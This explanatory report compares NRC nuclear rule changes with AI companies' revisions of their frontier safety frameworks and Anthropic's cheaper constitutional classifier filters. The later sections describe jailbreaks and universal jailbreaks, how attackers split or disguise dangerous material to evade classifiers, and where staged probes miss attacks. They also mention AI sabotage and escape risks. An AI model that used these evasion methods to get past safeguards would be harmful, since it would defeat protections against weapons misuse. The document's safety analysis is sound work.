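The changes to emergency planning deserve particular care, because evacuation is a separate layer of defence in depth. If an owner uses a PRA to justify both weaker equipment and a smaller emergency zone, one mistake in the PRA could weaken both layers.

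None of the changes in the NRC's announcement concerns the backfit rule, although the proposal would amend Part 50, which contains that rule. In its notices on ALARA and aircraft, the NRC applied the rule's existing definition and concluded that neither change was a backfit. It reasoned that it was relaxing requirements or adding options, without making any owner modify a plant.

The NRC can therefore remove a requirement without meeting the backfit rule's cost test, but may have to meet that test to bring it back. If it let the aircraft rule lapse, licensed ten reactors without the protection, and then decided this was a mistake, making the owners strengthen their plants would be a backfit. That would be harder to justify than requiring the protection at the design stage, because the work would probably cost much more at a finished plant. A careful analysis is therefore more useful before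 the rule lapses than afterwards.

The NRC is also changing many rules at once and citing some of them as reasons to drop others. In June 2026 it proposed new security requirements that the Union of Concerned Scientists says would "dramatically weaken" plants' protection against terrorists. That proposal bears on the aircraft rule, which also concerns a deliberate attack. When an owner asks for several changes at one plant, the NRC tracks their combined effect on risk. In the ALARA notice's section on cumulative effects, the NRC asks the public whether licensees would have enough time to comply and whether the rule might have unintended consequences, but it does not estimate how its rule changes would together affect risk.

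### Staff losses and outside review

Risk-informed alternatives need experienced reviewers. At South Texas, the owner abandoned its first model because the NRC's staff objected. A standard rule could spare later owners some of the work of seeking exemptions, but the NRC would still need people who can recognise a weak model.

The agency has been losing such people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that staff have been leaving at an unusually high rate and that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. He warned that the remaining staff might eventually have to do more than they could.

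The NRC is also reducing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It would no longer automatically review licence renewals, and the NRC would delete the provision for sending it licence amendments. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still request particular reviews. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change.

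The expected saving is about $390,000 a year, but the NRC could lose the kind of scrutiny the committee gave South Texas. That plant's request included licence amendments, and committee members pointed out that its low risk of a large release depended on fan coolers that other plants might not have. A similar request would still be novel enough to interest the committee, but the committee would review it only if the commissioners chose to send it.

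The evidence on the NRC's independence is mixed. The agency told the public that it "lacks any discretion" over whether to issue a sunset rule. Yet it acknowledged that the president had not named any regulation to remove and that the ones it chose lay outside his order, so it was the NRC that decided to include the aircraft rule. On radiation, it kept a scientific model that the president had criticised. It also changed some proposals after public comment. For example, National Law Review reports that it dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of their objections before it had decided whether to hear them.

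### What had become final by December 2026

In October the NRC completed what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300. Applicants for commercial licences may now support their case with tests and analyses from demonstration reactors built by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the change. The Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies in Oregon and New York were among the sceptics. Some opponents feared it would weaken independent review, and the NRC added a provision confirming that applicants must still meet every existing requirement.

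| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates for unused and duplicate rules | Final since 8 January 2026; the rules lapse on 8 January 2027 unless extended |
| Expiry date for the aircraft impact rule | Final since 8 April 2026; the rule lapses on 8 April 2027 unless extended |
| Use of government demonstration data | Final version issued in October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final; applies to proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026 |
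| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026 |
| Replacement of ALARA | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Reactor licensing package | Proposed in July 2026 |

Neither of the July proposals appears to have become final by the order's 23 November deadline. Opponents normally cannot challenge a rule in court until it is final. A challenge to the aircraft rule's expiry date could face a similar difficulty, because the NRC can reply that it has promised an analysis and has not yet removed anything.

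## AI companies change their safety commitments, 2025–2026

AI companies write many of their own commitments on catastrophic risk and can change them without asking a regulator, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant needs the NRC's permission to drop most safety requirements. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all gave themselves more freedom to relax these commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

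### How a frontier safety framework works

A company sets out these commitments in a *frontier safety framework*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. About a dozen other companies have since adopted one, including OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

The framework ties safeguards to what a model can do. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. Under the policy that applied from May 2025, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards if a model reached such a capability threshold, or if the company could not show that it had not. These safeguards included filters against misuse and security for the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to run a copy.

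A nuclear plant owner with a probabilistic risk assessment can compare the plant's core damage frequency with a numerical limit, but AI companies have no equivalent figure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most estimates of severe AI risk are qualitative. Numerical estimates often come from expert opinion, because there are no failure records like those for pumps and valves.

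Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The company publishes the new version with a log of the changes. The NRC can enforce a plant owner's written promises, but Anthropic's own board could release the company from the promises it made to the public.

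### A narrower security standard in 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security part of the third level, ASL-3. Eight days later it announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

ASL-3 security protects model weights against most thieves. It had never covered the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The May change also excluded other "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

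Anthropic argued that these insiders hardly affected the risk. The main danger at this level was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. They were more likely to get around the safeguards through a *jailbreak*, a request worded to defeat them, than through stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights anyway.

Consumers Power had made a similar argument at Big Rock Point, where it rejected shielding because the accidents in question made up only part of the total risk. Anthropic's argument is incomplete because having few possible thieves does not make the potential harm small. An employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unguarded copy.

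The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic changed the standard because the risk was low or because it could not meet the old one. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he thinks stopping employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but only low risk would support a claim that the change was safe.

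### The pledge to pause

The May 2025 policy also let Anthropic temporarily use quicker or simpler measures if it could not immediately provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, but only if those measures gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. If a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

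Cost had a limited role. If several temporary measures met the standard, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted customers least. Nuclear plant owners have the same limited freedom in choosing how to achieve adequate protection.

Anthropic's pledge had an exception in a footnote. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024.

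The pledge was therefore weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the general pledge. The table compares the May 2025 text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

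| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in use lacks the safeguards it needs | Use temporary measures that give the same assurance, or withdraw the model | Report the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Security for the weights is too weak | Use equivalent temporary security, or delete the weights | Keep at least ASL-3 protections, and treat stronger security as a recommendation for the whole industry |
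| A model in training becomes too capable for the existing security | Pause training | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic may go ahead, but the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Its change was like the owner in the flood example keeping its existing pumps but withdrawing a promise to shut down if it ever needed better ones and could not install them.

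### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it said, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that Anthropic's own models add little risk if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The other is that a pause would make the world less safe, because Anthropic does more good at the front of the field than it would further back. The second claim is plausible, but it depends on how much Anthropic's safety research helps, how far the company would fall behind, and whether its presence makes competitors move faster. Neither the policy nor the announcement estimates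 any of these.

Anthropic (2026) also said in the announcement that it was much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

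The same problem affected tests of whether a model could do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that could would have crossed a threshold requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming difficult and subjective, and published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

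This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to stop relying on a single test result, but a weaker reason to drop the consequence of failing the test. When NRC staff found too much uncertainty in South Texas's first model, the owner had to find a method that depended less on the disputed calculations.

Anthropic's third reason was that it might be unable to meet its future requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that meeting the higher requirements within about two years would have meant pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect was similar. This is a strong argument against promising such security on a fixed schedule, but it does not show that running a powerful model without that security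 is safe enough. The NRC could not accept difficulty as an excuse for inadequate protection.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Nuclear commissioners face the same temptation when they decide whether plants already have adequate protection. Without those consequences, Anthropic's risk assessments should be more candid, but they also have less effect on what the company does.

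Karnofsky thinks companies should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". He thinks burdensome measures with little benefit distract safety staff, encourage people to meet only the letter of a rule, and turn others against safety work. He credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses, but is unsure that the result was worth all the effort.

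His approach is a reasonable way to choose which safeguard to build first, but it cannot determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the safeguard with the best return may still leave a great deal of risk. A PRA has the same limitation.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now has to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, and it issued the first alongside version 3.0. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and some that only its staff use. It must describe the dangers and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant risk, the company must say so, even if it thinks competitors' models make its own contribution to that risk small.

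Anthropic's policy allows the company to count both the benefits of its models and its own contribution to safety research, and it sets no level of risk above which benefits stop counting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not weigh benefits in this way when it decides whether a nuclear plant gives adequate protection.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals, and reports its progress on them. It calls these goals public but not binding, and will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had launched the research projects on unusually strong security that it had promised in the first roadmap.

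Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. In the second situation, Anthropic must match their precautions before continuing.

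Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. Uncertainty about competitors also makes a delay less likely, because both commitments require strong or clear evidence about them, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. Under the nuclear rules, by contrast, an owner must show that a change is safe before getting permission to make it.

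Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point also matters in the British ALARP test, which begins with a presumption in favour of the safety measure.

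Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and called this a clarification. The July version also clarified when a model counts as highly capable. A model would not qualify if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of better ones. But the same threshold triggers the commitments to delay and the main requirement for outside review, so a narrow definition makes them less likely to apply.

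### Criticism of the change

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, but their opinion of it later improved. They still believe that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting a high risk and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic will largely be judging its own progress against goals it set itself.

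In their view, Anthropic could either keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer dropping it because using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not.

Fourth, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let someone outside management decide whether the exception applied. Version 3.0 requires both the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors, and Anthropic could have given them the same power over an exception to the pledge. It could still have continued in a dangerous race, but only if they agreed that it was in one.

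### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It covers the case where another developer releases a system with a capability that OpenAI classes as High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that capability if it meets four conditions:

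1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, which did not require the company to stay ahead of the competitor. Still, the third condition gives little protection when the competitor's safeguards are poor.

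In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people try to use AI to plan an attack. The competitor's safeguards stop half the attempts made with its model, and OpenAI's stop 99%. If 800 people use the competitor's model and 200 use OpenAI's because they know it better, 402 attempts get through. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60%. OpenAI is still more protective than the competitor, but 480 attempts now get through, an increase of 19%. If all 1,000 people had been using the competitor's model, the change would have made no difference.

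The first condition therefore matters most, and it depends on how attackers choose between models. OpenAI does not define "meaningful increase" in the clause, so it would have to decide for itself whether 19% was too much.

The second condition should prevent OpenAI from using the clause quietly. When OpenAI published a separate document on complying with new laws in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

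### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both companies' exceptions rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The idea is sound in itself, because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger, so restricting it would achieve little. Regulatory Guide 1.174 also uses a marginal measure when it limits how much a change may raise a plant's CDF.

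The result depends on the baseline, which can be what people could do without AI, the models of a particular year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's current one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They consider this unusual, pointing out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because another airline had killed more passengers.

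The comparison is also hard to make, because a company would need to know what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor's safeguards work, including secret ones. Anthropic struggled to establish whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, even with full access to the model.

Even a correct comparison with a competitor's model may not justify weaker safeguards. For deliberate misuse, it would do so only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. The case for weaker safeguards is weaker still for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault exposes more people to it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding another like it could double the danger.

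Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could say that the catastrophe would have been possible without its own, and neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

They compare the general problem to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner could say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Some courts would hold all the owners liable anyway.

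A fixed baseline has disadvantages too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a company held to the standards of 2023 could lose ground to less careful competitors, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a dangerous technique has become common knowledge, a filter that hides it may no longer be worth keeping, just as the new dam made the flood pumps unnecessary. A competitor's unsafe model is different because it increases the danger, even if one company can now do less about it.

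### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal comparisons can lead to *risk creep*, in which many small increases, each acceptable on its own, add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and that every company considers an increase of 10% too small to matter. If each new release raises the risk by that much, then after $n$ releases the yearly risk is

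$$R_n = 0.001 \times 1.1^n.$$

After seven releases, the risk has nearly doubled. After 24, which could be four from each of six companies, it is almost 1 in 100. The last release adds about nine times as much risk as the first, yet for each release the company can truthfully report an increase of only 10%.

The NRC's limits for nuclear plants guard against this because they are absolute, so a higher starting risk does not allow a larger step. The NRC can also track cumulative changes, because one owner controls the whole plant. For AI, someone would have to add up the effects of decisions by competing companies that keep much of the information needed secret. Williams and colleagues think risk is especially likely to build up unnoticed if no organization monitors the total.

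OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its competitor does not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening either. If every other company stays only slightly more careful than the least careful one, they can all still lower their safeguards most of the way to its level.

### Safety cases before training

Anthropic's new policy recommends that companies make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of following a fixed list of safeguards. Engineers call such an argument a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The safety reports of large British chemical sites serve a similar purpose.

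A safety case is easier to make before deployment than before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers both stages, since it proposes that companies explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. A safety case for training would have to rely on tests of earlier models, a forecast of the new model's capabilities, and evidence that the company can contain the model if the forecast is wrong.

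It would also need to state in advance what would stop training. Anthropic's old pledge did this by comparing a model's capabilities during training with those of a model that already needed ASL-3 security. Without such a condition, a company could revise its argument each time the model proved more capable than expected. South Texas's engineers had to redo their analysis when a single assumption changed, but a company halfway through an expensive training run would have a strong incentive to decide that its original argument still held.

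Anthropic says that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether the argument is good enough. Its recommendations are therefore more demanding than its own procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

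California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Under California's 2025 law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must record how and why they changed their framework and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Neither requirement obliges developers to get the authorities' approval before making a change.

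The EU code partly addresses comparison with competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a company take openly available models into account when it decides how well to secure its own. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safeguards against harmful behaviour or misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for complying with these laws, so a company could weaken its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document that the law covers. OpenAI's document mainly concerns models it has released. OpenAI says the document covers internally used models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

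### Who decides and who can refuse

The table compares these procedures with an exemption from an NRC regulation. For OpenAI, it draws on *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which describes a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence required | Whether cost or benefit counts | What becomes public | Whether an outsider can refuse |
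|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowers a required safeguard (May 2025 policy) | Board, after consulting the Trust | A competitor poses a serious risk without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would add little | Cost is not a stated ground | New policy, log of changes and acknowledgement of the overall risk | No |
| Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry (July 2026 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Report with a comparison of competitors | Benefits to the world count | Risk Report, with some parts removed | Only the Trust, when its approval is necessary |
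| OpenAI lowers its requirements (April 2025 clause) | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Confirmation of the competitor's release, and no meaningful increase in overall risk | Cost is not a stated ground | Acknowledgement of the change | The clause names nobody |
| A nuclear plant's owner gets an exemption | NRC | No undue risk, and special circumstances | Cost can count once the owner has shown that the plant is safe enough | The NRC's decision and reasons | Yes, the NRC |

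The Trust is the closest thing to an outside authority at either company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a model's training or release. If the Trust doesn't request a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

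## A cheaper filter against misuse of AI models, 2025–2026

An AI company can also keep a safety commitment and look for a cheaper way to meet it. Anthropic did this with the filter meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cutting the filter's computing cost by more than 95%. This is the closest AI counterpart to replacing one piece of safety equipment with another, because Anthropic paid people to attack both the old and new versions.

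### The first filter

The filter consists of *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. Another AI model writes example conversations from the list, and the classifiers are trained on them. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the main model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

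In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, which get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They reasoned that an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submitted attack got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useless as a product.

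The researchers then built a more practical filter, aimed at chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier filter, not on this cheaper one. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that a bounty programme had turned up one universal jailbreak.

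### How screening in stages saves money

The old design judged prompts and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by splitting up or disguising dangerous material until each part looked harmless. A single classifier that read the prompt and answer together roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run.

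The researchers reduced the cost by screening in two stages. A cheap detector checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two checks, as shares of the main model's own computing, and $e$ the share of traffic that the first check escalates. The average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e \times c_2.$$

As an example with invented figures, suppose the first check adds 1% overhead and sends 4% of traffic to a second check that adds 25%. The average overhead is 1% + 0.04 × 25%, or 2%, compared with 25% if the second check ran on all traffic.

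The average cost can never fall below the cost of the first check, so making that check cheap matters most. In the first staged version, the first check was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore about 0.43 times that of the second classifier, and the first check accounted for 77% of that average.

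The final version uses a *probe* as the detector. As the main model reads and writes, it produces many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to get a danger score, which takes almost no extra computation. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation for checking fell to about 0.055 times that of a second check. This is an eighth of the previous figure, matching the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

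Some of the savings came from a more efficient second classifier, which had already cut the cost to a third before the researchers added a first stage. Anthropic says the complete filter would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second classifier costs the same whatever model it is used with.

### What a miss by the first detector does

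The costly classifier checks only what the first detector flags, so it can't stop an attack that the first detector misses. Suppose the costly classifier would stop 99 out of 100 attacks if it checked everything, but the first detector flags only 95. At least five attacks then get through instead of one.

A company can reduce these misses by making the first detector more sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computing but does not itself cause a refusal. In the example, escalating 20% of traffic instead of 4% would raise the average computing overhead from 2% to 6%, still less than a quarter of the overhead of checking everything. Anthropic's system works this way. Its probe escalated 5.5% of live traffic, but the second stage cleared about 99% of that, so the system refused only 0.05% of traffic.

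The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that their errors are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each can correct the other's mistakes. This independence is a disadvantage at the first stage, where the probe runs alone and may clear an attack that the classifier would have caught.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the staged system still stopped more attacks than the second classifier did when it checked every exchange. The better combined score evidently more than made up for the attacks the probe missed. But recorded attacks cannot change in response to a new filter, so the tests with live attackers are better evidence.

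### How the old and new filters compared

The table shows each version's results. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Computing cost (old filter = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
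| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported, but the evidence on protection is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the old filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably stronger than the old filter, but it could be slightly weaker. The testers also found too few weaknesses to show whether it is stronger or weaker than the version without a probe.

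The testing conditions also changed for the last two versions. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with scoring guides, which probably made attacks easier. But they also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so testers had less reason to submit them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

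The fall in refusals is smaller than the 87% that Anthropic describes, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073%, so on their figures the drop is about a third. Adding the probe increased refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the machine-learning conference ICLR gives the 0.036% rate and a smaller cost saving because it describes the version without a probe.

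The 0.05% figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the filter scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. This is a good way to measure false alarms but not missed attacks, because a disguised attack that gets past the filter looks like ordinary traffic.

### New attacks and rare, severe misuse

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final version. Participants had not found one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final version therefore shows that such an attack is hard to find, but it is weak evidence that none exists.

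Government testers have repeatedly found ways past these filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found several universal jailbreaks in early versions of Anthropic's filter. One led Anthropic to redesign the filter instead of just blocking that attack. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks, which it said succeeded against both Anthropic's classifiers and the filter on prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.

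These outside checks show that determined experts can defeat the filters, but not whether the cheaper version is easier to defeat than the more expensive one. Finding that out would require the same testers to spend equal time attacking each version while it guards the same model, and no outside body appears to have published such a comparison.

The tests also measure one kind of misuse, in which an attacker needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why blocking some answers may be enough. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. But an expert who already knows nine steps needs only one answer, and has a 60% chance of getting it. An attack that gave only that answer would not count as a serious weakness in the tests, though it might do great harm.

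This limitation matters more as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, says that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A test based on what amateurs need may therefore miss some of the danger.

### Changes in the model and longer conversations

The probe in the final version reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model's activations would have different meanings, so Anthropic has to train and test a new probe when it changes the model. An ordinary classifier is easier to move to another model because it reads text, though it might still miss new ways of disguising an answer.

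Google has found another weakness in probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were cheap and effective, but those trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones. In the test on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange to at most 20,000 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The test therefore did not cover longer conversations, where Google's experience suggests that a probe may be least reliable.

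OpenAI also screens in stages, but its first check looks for a subject instead of an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier for GPT-5 decides whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that costs more to run examines it. An attacker has to hide the subject completely to get past the first check. The disadvantage is that harmless biology conversations, such as those about students' homework, also go to the second classifier. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies), a British tester reports finding attacks on both companies' systems and helping to fix them.

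### What stands behind the new filter

Anthropic did not keep the old pair of classifiers as a fallback in the system Cunningham and colleagues describe. They note that a separate check on answers could have been an extra layer, but chose a simpler design. The costly classifier remains as the second stage, where it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses.

Once the probe clears a request, as it does for 94.5% of traffic, the only remaining safeguards are the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and any later review of conversations. That training added little protection in 2025. On a sample of the attacks from the first bounty programme, it reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

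Anthropic added more layers of protection for Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It kept its standard classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and added broader ones that blocked almost all questions about biology. It also began storing customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this hurt its relations with customers. The 1% figure for computing therefore covers only a small part of the burden of protecting this model.

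### Filters in use

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass exposed only abilities that weaker models already had. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

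According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The episode shows that a company can repair a filter within weeks, but that a narrow repair can make the filter worse for ordinary users. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model. This gives the user a fallback but does not catch attacks that the filter misses.

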